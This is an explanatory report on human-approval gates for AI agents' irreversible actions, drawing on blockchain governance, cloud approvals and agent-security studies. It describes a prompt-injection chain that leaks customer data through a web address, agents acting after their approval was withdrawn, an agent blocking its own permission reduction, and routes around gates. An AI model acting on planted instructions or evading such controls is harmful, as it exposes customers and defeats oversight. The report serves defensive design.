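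On 16 April 2022, an attacker deposited enough in Beanstalk to submit two proposals. The next day, the attacker gained a temporary two-thirds majority with a flash loan, a loan taken out and repaid within a single transaction, and used the emergency route to carry out a proposal that sent the system's funds to the attacker. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft at about $77 million in users' assets other than Beanstalk's own tokens. The security company Halborn puts the total at $181 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million.

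Beanstalk's project leads blamed the way it measured support. According to The Paypers, they wrote that Beanstalk "did not use a flash loan resistant measure" of the votes in favour. Compound instead records everyone's voting weight after the two-day review and before voting begins, so tokens borrowed during the vote don't count.

The order of the steps also mattered. The proposals were public for a day before they had the votes to pass. The attacker then gained the majority and used it in the same transaction, which left no time to react between approval and execution. A wait after the vote, like Compound's, would have given people two days to respond. An agent's queue should likewise start its delay after the last approval, because until then people may have ignored a request that looked unlikely to succeed.

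Beanstalk Farms reports that it received an immediate alert and used its emergency power to shut off voting and pause the system. By then the attacker had taken the money.

### Emergency powers to stop

Compound separates the power to stop from the power to act. A group of community members controls its Pause Guardian address through a multisig. The guardian can switch off four functions, including new loans and transfers, but can't switch them back on. It also can't prevent customers from repaying loans or withdrawing their money. Someone who stole enough keys to control the guardian could disrupt the service but couldn't use that power to empty it.

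Compound later gave the same group the power to cancel malicious proposals, but voters must renew that power periodically. A newer version of OpenZeppelin's *Governance* includes an optional guardian who can cancel a proposal at any stage. Beanstalk now lets its multisig act without a vote to cancel transactions or, with public notice, to make emergency fixes. The power to make fixes is riskier than the power to cancel, since whoever controls the multisig could pass off an attack as an urgent repair.

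Some evidence suggests that small groups respond much faster. *Legitimate Overrides*, which analyses 705 incidents in cryptocurrency systems, reports a median containment time of about 30 minutes when a project team's multisig could intervene, compared with days for votes by token holders. The multisigs also protected 2.5 times as much money. But multisigs and token holders may have faced different kinds of attack, so speed may not explain the whole difference.

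People with emergency powers tried to intervene for 80.6% of the money at risk but recovered only 26.5% of it, a gap of $7.7 billion.

The same analysis gives a formula for choosing an emergency mechanism. In plain words, its expected cost is

standing cost + Σ (chance of incident) × (response time × damage per hour + disruption)

where the sum runs over the kinds of incident. The standing cost covers the danger of giving somebody the power at all, and the disruption is the harm that using it does to everyone else. If a runaway agent did $10,000 of damage an hour, stopping it after half an hour would limit the loss to $5,000, while waiting three days for a committee would cost $720,000. A power that can only stop the agent also has a low standing cost, because misusing it does less harm.

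### Multi-party approval in the cloud

Cloud providers offer similar controls for some dangerous operations. AWS introduced multi-party approval in 2025. An administrator sets up an approval team and chooses how many members must approve a protected operation before AWS runs it. Changing or deleting an active team also requires the team's approval, so an intruder with only an administrator's password can't replace the approvers.

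AWS applies this control by type of operation rather than by amount of money. It first offered the control for access to isolated backup vaults, which a company may need after losing control of the account that owns them. But AWS decides which operations are covered, and a company can't use the control to hold an agent's email or a payment to a supplier. The company would need to build those holds into its own gate.

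Microsoft Azure protects backups with a separate object called a Resource Guard. To switch off soft deletion, an administrator needs permission on both the guard and the backup vault. Microsoft recommends that a different person own the guard. A person or agent with both permissions could switch off soft deletion without anyone else's approval.

### A queue for an agent's irreversible actions

An organisation can build the same cycle into an agent's gate by dividing the powers as follows:

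| Power | Who has it | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The agent | Change a request after submitting it |
| Approve | Two people with separate sources of information | Approve a summary instead of the exact call |
| Cancel | Any approver, or a monitoring program | Start or change an action |
| Execute | The gate, after the approvals and the delay | Run anything except the stored call |
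| Pause | Whoever is on call | Restart the agent or skip the queue |

The agent shouldn't be able to cancel other people's requests. An older version of OpenZeppelin's *Governance* warns about a "proposer fight", in which proposers cancel operations they disagree with, including their own removal. Similarly, an agent that could cancel any request could block an administrator's pending request to reduce its permissions. It might do this without any hostile aim, just because having fewer permissions would interfere with its task.

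A monitoring model suits the cancelling role because it can delay a good action but can't start a bad one. A faulty monitor could still cancel every request. A company could adapt Optimism's rising threshold by letting the monitor cancel a request once but requiring a person to agree before it cancels the replacement.

A pause needs exceptions, like the ones that let Compound's customers withdraw. If an agent has suspended 30,000 customers by mistake, the person on call should be able to stop further suspensions without blocking the tool that restores accounts. Restarting the agent can go through a slower process, once people know what went wrong.

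A company's queue usually lacks some of the protection a blockchain provides, because it is an ordinary database whose administrator may be able to shorten a delay or edit a stored call. As with backups, the agent must not have that administrator's credentials or another route to the same action, such as the password to an email account that the gate doesn't control. Before anyone switches the queue off, they should void everything in it, including cancelled requests, for the reason Optimism gives.

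Finally, anyone can inspect a public blockchain, whereas only a few employees may be able to see a company's queue. So the company has to name people to read it and arrange cover for their holidays.

### What waiting costs

The average number of requests waiting equals the number that arrive per day multiplied by the delay in days. With a 24-hour delay, an agent that makes eight irreversible calls a day would have about eight requests waiting, which one person could easily read. An agent that sends 400 letters a day would have about 400 waiting, and a long delay would mostly hold up letters that nobody was reading.

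The company can compare the cost of waiting with the loss it prevents. In the earlier example, the expected loss from emailing the customer list was $500. With the same detection and cancellation times, a 24-hour delay would prevent about 96% of that loss, or $482. If each hour of waiting costs the company more than about $20, the delay costs more than it saves.

An approver may be better than a fixed delay when waiting is expensive, because good actions can go ahead as soon as someone answers instead of always waiting the full period. If waiting costs $100 an hour, a 24-hour delay would cost $2,400 to save $482. One approver who answers within half an hour and catches half of the mistakes would save $250 for at most $50 of waiting, plus the cost of the approver's time.

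Some offers expire before the delay ends. If a supplier holds a price only until 6 p.m. today, putting the order in a 24-hour queue means losing that price. When the agent submits a request, the gate should compare the deadline with the delay and send the request to a person immediately if the offer would expire first.

Waiting can also do irreversible harm. When a food company discovers that a batch is contaminated, it needs to warn customers quickly, but it can't unsend a warning email. A rule based only on whether an action can be undone would delay the email, and customers may fall ill in the meantime. The decision to delay an action must therefore also depend on whether the effects of waiting can be undone.

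An agent can sometimes split an urgent action into a reversible part that it does now and an irreversible part that waits. If a password leaks, the agent can disable the account immediately and leave deleting it for later. If the agent has published a confidential document, it can take the page offline immediately and leave any announcement for later.

The contamination warning can't be split like this. For such cases, the company can write a short list of urgent actions in advance and have someone on call to approve them within minutes. The list should mainly contain actions that stop something or warn someone, and leave out payments, disclosures and permission changes. The agent shouldn't be able to add to the list or decide for itself that another action is an emergency, since a fraudulent invoice may also be marked "urgent".

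## Applying the rules to chains of actions and to stale approvals

A gate that checks each action separately can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Reading the customer list changes nothing, and sending a message may be routine, but an agent that does both can disclose the list. An approval can also become stale if the facts behind it change before the action runs.

### One chain, call by call

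Suppose a company asks its agent to find out why some deliveries were late. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the courier's email about the delays, telling the agent to look up the affected customers on a certain "tracking page". The table shows each call's class on its own, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and the class it should have at that point in the chain.

| Call | Class alone | Class in this chain | Reason |
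|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the courier's email | R0 | R0 | Changes nothing, but the session now contains an outsider's text |
| 2. Search the database for late orders | R0 | R0 | Changes nothing, but the session now contains private data |
| 3. Save the customers' names and addresses in a project file | R1 | R1 | The company can restore the file |
| 4. Open the "tracking page" | R0 | R4 | The web address could carry customers' details to an outsider |
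| 5. Let anyone with the link read the project file | R3 | R4 | The file now contains private data |
| 6. Email the findings to the courier | R4 | R4 | The email goes to an outsider in any case |

A gate is most likely to miss the fourth call, because opening a page normally counts as reading. But opening a page sends its address to the site, and if the address ends with a customer's name and street, the site's operator receives both. The gate often can't detect private data in an address, since the agent may have encoded it, so it has to raise the class whenever disclosure is possible.

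Restorable edits can also become permanent as they accumulate. Suppose a system keeps the last 100 versions of each file, and an agent makes 150 small edits to a file, saving after each one. The company could have undone each edit when the agent made it, but by the end the system has discarded the original. A 30-day undo window has the same weakness if the agent changes one price a day and nobody notices for six weeks. The gate can prevent this by copying the file before the first edit and keeping the copy until someone has reviewed the whole job. Without that copy, an edit that would push the original out of the history should no longer count as R1.

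A chain of actions can change the number that a gate checks. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that requires extra review for any application with three or more exceptions to its guidelines. The first step finds four. Later steps correct an address, remove a duplicate claim and judge a discrepancy too small to matter, each within its authority. The gate then counts one exception and lets the application through. More accurate checks of the individual steps wouldn't help, because no step broke its own rules. The gate would have to count the exceptions from the original documents.

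### Rules that track a session

The session guard that Waghmare and Sufi tested records what the agent has read. After the agent reads any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless all the destinations are on an approved list. In the example, it would request a person's approval before the fourth call.

In their replay of recorded runs, this guard asked about all 29 identifiable attack actions. The table compares it with other rules and includes the requests each would have made in the 1,209 runs without attacks.

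| Rule | Attack actions caught | Requests in harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every change (read/write rule) | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Session guard, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |
| Session guard, with web visits as possible disclosures | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The third row shows that the guard's whole advantage over the read/write rule came from treating web visits as possible disclosures. A company could presumably get much of that benefit by adding this rule to a read/write gate.

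The sample was also narrow. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, but the researchers could link only 29 of these to a particular action and left out the rest. Every run used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and a newer model might be vulnerable to different attacks.

The guard also did little to reduce the number of approvals. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs that succeeded would have needed no approval under the guard, compared with 118 under the read/write rule. The researchers left the list of approved destinations empty, so a company with a well-chosen list might do slightly better.

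Muruaga uses a list of forbidden combinations instead. The gate records the type of each action in a session and refuses any action that would complete a combination on the list, such as reading confidential data and then sending something outside. An attacker can avoid that pair by having the agent copy the data into another file and send it through an internal channel, so the list also needs some longer sequences.

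If every forbidden outcome requires at least one listed pair of actions, no series of permitted actions can produce it, because the gate would refuse whichever action in the pair came second. This guarantee depends on the list being complete. In tests on 544 attempted data thefts, the full list stopped all of them, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair.

In a harder test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly into the run, as if the attacker controlled the model. The gate stopped every data theft, whereas 75% to 100% succeeded without it, depending on the type of work. But a rule about combinations does little against a single harmful action. In the tests that included the 544 thefts, 60.4% of attacks that did direct harm still got through.

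The gate also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve the actions that needed approval and by 13.9 points when the gate refused all of those actions.

The gate could avoid some of these refusals by tracking where each argument came from. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, while text in the invoice says to pay account C. The agent can take the amount from the invoice, but it has to take the account from the user. PROVISO trains a small neural network to make such distinctions. A company could start with ordinary code that checks the few arguments that determine who receives something, such as account numbers and email addresses.

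### Approvals that don't match the action

An AI agent can do more than its approval covers. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws) for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed the flaws in all 17.

In 12 cases, the approval never covered what the agent did. For example, Cursor's installation dialog left out some of a command's arguments, so the user approved a command without seeing all of it. In the other five, the approval still applied after the facts had changed. An OpenClaw user could approve a script, and the agent could then run it after someone had rewritten it. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the set doesn't show how common such flaws are across agent products.

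Santos-Grueiro proposes checking the approval again at the moment of commitment, when the action takes effect. Suppose a manager approves deleting three dormant customer accounts, and the gate then waits 24 hours. Before the deletion, five things have to be true:

1. **Grant:** the manager hasn't withdrawn the approval, and it covers this deletion.
2. **Premises:** the facts behind the approval still hold. None of the three customers has logged in since.
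3. **Dependencies:** every earlier step that the deletion relies on has finished, such as a backup.
4. **Binding:** the call deletes exactly those three accounts.
5. **Eligibility:** nobody has cancelled the task or replaced it with another.

The same approval must meet all five conditions. Suppose one manager approves version 7 of a list of accounts to delete, and someone then adds an account. A second manager approves version 8 but withdraws the approval an hour later. A gate that checked each condition separately would find one approval that is still valid (the first) and one that covers the current list (the second). It would allow the deletion even though no valid approval covers version 8.

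CommitGate, the program that makes this check, gets each fact from the service responsible for it, not from the agent. The service that carries out the action then repeats the check as part of the same operation, so nothing can change between the check and the action. If a different service handles approvals, it issues a single-use reservation that expires after a set time. Someone who withdraws the approval before the reservation expires may be too late to stop the action.

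### What agents do when an approval changes

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents would notice on their own that an approval was no longer valid. Five models worked on 18 tasks, with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The table shows how often agents completed the task without valid authority when the service didn't check for it.

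| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Tool for checking the status |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

(Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused some requests.)

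A notice worked well for the three strongest models. A status tool helped only if the agent used it. After the change, GPT used it in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12. Even a careful agent can't notice a change that happens after it last looks, so the service still has to check. When the service checked, no unauthorized change got through, but that was certain in advance because the service and the scoring applied the same rule.

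A refusal doesn't have to end the task. In a coding test, someone revoked the agent's permission to publish to the live system after the agent had read that permission. A service that checked only whether the code and its destination had changed published all 12 of the strongest models' updates despite the revocation. CommitGate refused them, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent published instead to a test system, where it had separate permission. The agent's instructions named that alternative, and a company could include one in its own agents' instructions.

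CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. Unnecessary refusals are a bigger problem than this delay. When 16 workers tried to change the same record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the other 15 approvals out of date. Tying an approval only to the facts that matter, such as a supplier's bank account, would avoid many of these refusals. But if the company leaves out a fact that does matter, a stale approval can pass.

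### Keeping a record of what the approver saw

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, also check approvals just before an irreversible action, but they put more emphasis on recording what the approver saw. Their system allows the action only if four conditions hold:

1. The steps that the agent actually took included the required approval.
2. The approver decided under the version of the policy that the system fixed at the start of the job.
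3. The item that the agent is about to release, such as a code change, is identical to the one the person approved.
4. If the system is reusing an earlier approval, the circumstances match, the approver is still qualified, and the reuse has its own record.

Fixing the policy at the start makes it easy to reconstruct a decision later, but the company may tighten the policy while the job is running. The four conditions also don't cover an approver who has changed their mind. For an action that waits 24 hours in a queue, Santos-Grueiro's check of the current facts is safer. The company can still keep the fuller record for audits.

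Reusing approvals could reduce approval fatigue, but the evidence is mixed. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded decisions and reused an earlier one when the circumstances matched exactly. This would have avoided 0.9% of code reviews, 16.8% of translation reviews and 72.0% of decisions about writing suggestions. But in about 38% of the avoided decisions about writing, the reused answer differed from what the person had decided. A rule that skipped reviews of supposedly low-risk translations did worse, with an outcome that differed from the person's decision in about 63% of the extra reviews it avoided.

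The researchers haven't tested the system in live use, and a decision that differs from the recorded one isn't always a mistake. Still, given this evidence, reusing approvals for irreversible actions would be unwise.

### Passing limits on to sub-agents

Many agents divide a job among sub-agents, which they start and instruct. A sub-agent should never have more authority than the agent that started it. Otherwise an agent could get around any limit by delegating the forbidden step.

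*DelegateGuard* (2026) applies this rule to the data a sub-agent may see, what it may do with the data, and where it may send the results. In one example, an agent may read confidential contracts and send summaries only to the user or inside the company. The agent starts a sub-agent to format a summary and tries to let the sub-agent send data to an outside web address as well. The system refuses before the sub-agent receives any work.

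If an agent with $100 left starts three sub-agents that each inherit a $100 limit, together they could spend $300. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) therefore requires that the budgets of sub-agents working in parallel add up to no more than the first agent has left. This rule is somewhat inflexible, because if each sub-agent gets $33 and one needs $50, it has to stop and ask, even if the other two have spent nothing.

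Sub-agents should also inherit the session's history. If the main agent reads the customer list and passes it to a sub-agent whose record is empty, the session guard would treat the sub-agent's first web visit as harmless. Instructions can also lose information when agents pass them on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes agents that pass on only a summary of the user's request, until a tool receives a call with valid credentials but no link to what the user authorized. The gate itself should therefore attach the user's identity and the original limits to every call.

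*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that sub-agents can keep running unsupervised after the main agent is stopped, and recommends passing the stop signal down to them. It also recommends checking authority again at every sensitive action, which would catch a sub-agent that missed the signal. These checks add some delay, and a sub-agent that stops halfway may leave partial work that someone has to undo.

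### Keeping totals across sessions and agents

Limits on each agent don't control what all the agents do together. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents, each of which could place orders of up to $50,000. The company was willing to risk losing $250,000 in total. When a supplier's price jumped, many agents decided to buy at the same time. Every order passed its own check, but the unrecoverable loss averaged 2.4 times the company's limit. With 1,000 agents and the same limit, it reached 48 times.

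Mohammadi's remedy is a shared budget for losses that nobody can recover. Before each action, the gate calculates a charge c, a cautious estimate of the loss that would remain after any refund or repair. It allows the action only if

reserved + committed + c ≤ B

where B is the budget, "committed" covers the charges for completed actions, and "reserved" covers those for actions that the gate has allowed but the agents haven't completed. The condition has to hold for the agent, for its group of agents and for the whole company. In the simulation, an average order lost 25% of its value, but the gate charged 52%, which was enough to cover 95% of orders. The company's losses then stayed within the limit in all 300 runs.

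The gate has to reserve the charge before the action runs. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agents may act at the same time. If a team has spent $200 of a $250 budget, two agents could each see $50 left and each spend $40. Reacting to losses is also too late. In Mohammadi's simulation, a rule that halted every agent once losses reached the limit still let losses grow to 2.2 times the limit when reports arrived slowly.

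The shared budget let through only 14% of the orders in the rush, and ordinary purchases then had to wait until the budget was renewed. A separate budget for each group of agents reduces this problem. When one group misbehaved, giving it its own smaller budget raised the share of another group's work that went ahead from 48% to 89%.

The estimates can also be wrong for many actions at once. When the price jump also made orders harder to cancel, so that the average order lost 75% of its value instead of 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of runs. Agents often react alike. In recorded tests with planted instructions, Mohammadi found that a single instruction led an average of 84% of agents to take the same outside action.

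Records must also last beyond one session. An agent that reads the customer list on Monday and saves it in its long-term memory could send it out on Tuesday, after the session guard has reset. Muruaga's gate doesn't catch this. One solution is to treat loading the memory as reading private data. But an agent that has worked with customers for months would then need approval for almost every outgoing call, unless somebody checks its memory and removes what it no longer needs.

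### Keeping the gate out of the agent's control

The gate has to run outside the model because a model can ignore instructions. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, compared such a gate with instructions alone. They work for Redpanda, a data-software company that has built such a gate for its own systems. Agents saw or revealed protected data, or completed a forbidden action, in 57.6% of trials with instructions alone and 0.2% of trials with the gate.

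The share of requests that agents fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. But an agent can fulfil a request by breaking a rule, and the share of trials in which the agent did useful work without a breach rose by about 22 percentage points. The tests used simulated business systems, so a company should measure both effects on its own tasks.

The gate also needs to be the only route to the action. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor usually run commands where they can reach the user's own credentials, so an agent could publish code without going through the gate. If only the gate holds the credential, the agent can't bypass it. The drawback is that work stops whenever the gate fails, because letting calls through would remove the protection.

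Giving unrecognised tools the strictest class, as Waghmare and Sufi do, will block some harmless work until someone classifies the tool, but staff will notice and can fix it. Excessive leniency is harder to notice. When Mohammadi set the charges at half their proper level, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs, and the gate's own records did not show this. Charges at four times the proper level let through only 5% of the proposed spending, which any purchasing department would soon complain about.

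Finally, the agent must not be able to change its own permissions, or it could remove every other limit. In the gate that Millstone and colleagues describe, the data owner sets the upper limit on what any agent may do, and an agent's developers can only lower it. The system identifies each agent by a label that the agent can't change, so an agent can't claim to be one with wider access.

Permissions can also be stored in what look like ordinary files. In one of the Cursor advisories, a user approved a connection to a tool, and the approval still applied after someone edited the command in the connection's settings file. The gate's settings should therefore be somewhere the agent can't write, even if it may edit everything else in the project. An agent that needs a permission it lacks will then have to wait for an administrator, so the company should have someone available to answer such requests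 during working hours.

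## Setting the levels for one agent: a worked example

Most of the controls described so far rely on a person who can refuse a bad action. To decide which actions are worth that person's time, a company needs to know how often the person would refuse.

### What an approval is worth

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them before starting work. Most prompts concern harmless commands, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. A better test of their attention is to plant a bad request and count how many users notice it.

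Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor gave them coding work in a test environment and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Claude Code's classifier, which can review commands in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

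The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, a decline known as approval fatigue. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. So a company may gain little by asking a tired person to confirm commands that a good classifier has already allowed.

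The setting was artificial because the testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer responsible for a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result when it made the classifier the default. The classifier also did better in real use, but that evidence is less clear. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users mostly chose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic doesn't suggest relying on the classifier alone for high-stakes changes to live systems.

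Developers' own accounts also suggest that many approvals are quick. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. For individual types of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The overall share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code and 67% among those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. It was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't (43%). A quick approval can be reasonable when the action is familiar, so these figures don't count mistakes.

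People did better at supervising everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. Of these participants, 79% stopped the assistant from posting publicly that they were travelling and 65% stopped it from permanently deleting an old timesheet, but only 12% stopped it from calling the airport to confirm a flight. Approving the call wasn't always an error, because a user might be glad of it.

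The two experiments differ in too many ways for us to be sure what caused the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%, but the wording of the requests probably contributed. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of each action, while coding agents often show a command such as "python3 setup.py", which looks routine whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file damage and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do to the files. Some reports had both problems.

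### When asking pays

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, and H the average unrecoverable loss if it is, allowing for the chance that someone reverses it. Let c be the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong actions that they refuse, and k the cost of asking. If nobody asks, the expected loss is p·H. If somebody does, the expected cost is p·H·(1 − c) + k. Asking is therefore cheaper when

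p · H · c > k

or, put another way, when H is greater than k/(p·c).

Suppose k is $2, which pays for three minutes of a reviewer's time at $40 an hour. Suppose also that 2% of customers share a name and postcode with another customer, and that half the time the search tool returns the wrong one first. When this happened in tests by Zhao and colleagues, two of the newest models changed the wrong customer's account in about a fifth of conversations. That gives a p of 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.002. Asking for the customer's street, as in those tests, could bring this part of p close to zero without any approvals.

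The smallest loss worth asking about then depends on the catch rate:

| Catch rate | Where the rate comes from | Asking pays if H is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | $20,000 |
| 13.6% | All of Anthropic's testers | about $7,400 |
| 59.6% | Yan's participants who approved every action | about $1,700 |
| 89% | Claude Code's classifier | about $1,100 |

A classifier's check costs far less than $2, so its threshold is much lower than $1,100. If a check costs one cent, it is worth running when the possible loss is above about $6, provided the classifier rarely blocks good actions.

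Rules for voice agents and robots have the same structure. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (Latif, Sandu and colleagues, 2026) derives one for voice agents that assumes asking always resolves the doubt, which amounts to setting c at 1. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) allows for imperfect answers, assuming that 80% of a person's answers are correct, 15% are useless and 5% are wrong. With its example penalties, a robot that diagnoses its fault correctly 40% of the time should ask, while one that is right 80% of the time should act. If the penalty for asking is high enough, the robot should never ask, however poor its diagnosis.

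Reviewers also refuse some good actions. In Yan's experiment, participants who reviewed every action allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required and refused about 6%. If refusing a legitimate refund costs the company $10 in complaints and extra work, these refusals add about 60 cents to k.

### Why fewer requests may help

Yan's participants took about eight seconds per prompt. At $40 an hour, that time costs about nine cents, so even with a catch rate of 13.6%, the rule would have the agent ask about any loss above roughly $320. But the nine cents covers only the reviewer's time. If a harmless request makes the reviewer less likely to catch the next dangerous one, k should include that loss too.

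*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this effect with 125 coding actions. In one version, the reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request. When the gate referred every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it referred 64% of actions, 42% did. Because the simulation assumes this rate of fatigue, it shows that asking about everything can be less safe, but it doesn't measure how tired real reviewers become.

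Fatigue can also help an attacker, who might surround one malicious request with dozens of harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the gate required approval for 88% of routine actions, an attack with 50 harmless actions succeeded 40% of the time. When the gate required approval for 26%, the attack didn't begin to work until it included about 100 harmless actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce approval fatigue deliberately. It would help to limit requests per hour and have the gate pause the agent once it reaches the limit.

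People also tend to miss things they rarely see. In an experiment similar to baggage X-ray screening, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when fewer than 1% did. Removing harmless requests may therefore also help people catch the dangerous ones, because these would make up a larger share of the requests that remain.

The evidence isn't all favourable. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled eight of the 18 actions, so participants received ten prompts. They blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the 18-prompt group did. We can't learn much about fatigue from a session of a few minutes, but a company shouldn't assume its reviewers will improve just because it asks them less often.

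People who set the levels may also choose "ask" to avoid deciding. Yan let a third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The group chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of overreaching actions.

### Where the rule breaks down

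The rule treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million the same as a 1% chance of losing $1,000, because the expected loss is $10 in both cases. A company that couldn't survive the larger loss should not treat them the same. Requiring approval wouldn't be enough, since even a reviewer who catches 89% of bad actions lets through about one in nine. For actions that could cause such a loss, the company should remove the agent's access or limit how much one action can affect.

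The rule also requires p, which a company may not know. If an agent has taken an action 300 times without a mistake, p could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, with a $2 request and a 13.6% catch rate, asking is worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $1,500, rather than $7,400. Using the highest value of p consistent with the records is safer.

Benchmark scores don't give p directly. Latif and colleagues cite a test in which a text agent completed 85% of 278 customer-service tasks, but an agent can fail a task without taking any harmful action. Tests with deliberate traps can overstate p because ordinary customers set fewer traps. In one task from *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), a support ticket contains a customer's claim that the company has already approved a 20% credit. Agents committed some kind of violation in 40% of 2,304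 runs and sent sensitive data to the wrong audience in 249 (11%). Fraudsters, however, will concentrate on the actions that pay, so p is probably higher for a large refund than for a small one.

### A customer-service agent

Suppose an online marketplace with 30,000 customers uses an agent to answer their messages. A person must approve any action above $500, and the agent does everything else alone. The company wants to compare this amount-only rule with one that combines reversibility, blast radius, amount and novelty.

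The matrix of reversibility and blast radius requires at least one approval for every irreversible action. This agent would make about 289 approval requests per 1,000 actions, because every reply to a customer and every $40 refund would need approval. Refunds count as irreversible here because only the customer can send the money back.

The combined rule therefore makes exceptions for these two actions, where fixed checks can keep the loss small. The gate sends $40 refunds only to the card that paid for the order, allows one per order, and stops at $5,000 a day. It lets the agent reply only to the customer who opened the case, and it blocks attachments and access to other customers' records while the agent works on that case. These exceptions relax the earlier advice that a small amount should never lower the level of control, and they would be unwise without the checks.

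| Action | Amount | Class | Blast radius | Novelty | Amount-only rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | $0 | No effect | 1 customer | Routine | Act alone | Act alone |
| Refund $40 | $40 | Irreversible | 1 customer | Routine | Act alone | Act and notify, up to the daily cap |
| Refund $900 | $900 | Irreversible | 1 customer | Unusual amount | Ask one person | Ask one person |
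| Order a $700 replacement | $700 | Restorable until dispatch | 1 customer | Routine | Ask one person | Act and notify |
| Reply to the customer who opened the case | $0 | Irreversible | 1 customer | Routine | Act alone | Act alone if the checks pass |
| Email one other person | $0 | Irreversible | 1 person, plus anyone the email mentions | New recipient | Act alone | Ask one person |
| Change a seller's payout account | $0 | Irreversible after the next payout | 1 seller | New bank account | Act alone | Ask one person, then wait |
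| Email all customers | $0 | Irreversible | 30,000 customers | Rare | Act alone | Ask two people |
| Delete an account | $0 | Restorable for 30 days | 1 customer | Occasional | Act alone | Act and notify |
| Export customer data | $0 | Irreversible | 30,000 customers | Rare | Act alone | Never act |

Account deletion is restorable only if the company uses soft deletion and has tested it. If the agent asks to delete more than 50 accounts at once, the request goes to a person.

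Changing a payout account costs nothing and affects one seller, but it could send a month's sales to a thief. The reviewer calls the seller at a number that was on file before the request. The gate then delays payouts to the new account and notifies the seller at their old email address, so the seller can object before any money leaves, even if the reviewer makes a mistake.

The form of the request also matters. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the differences between old and new code were less likely to approve several types of risky action without close review. The payout request could similarly show the old and new account numbers side by side. IMDA recommends short requests that state the risk, and suggests that reviewers write down their reasons for high-risk decisions. For a payout change, the reviewer could record whom they phoned and when.

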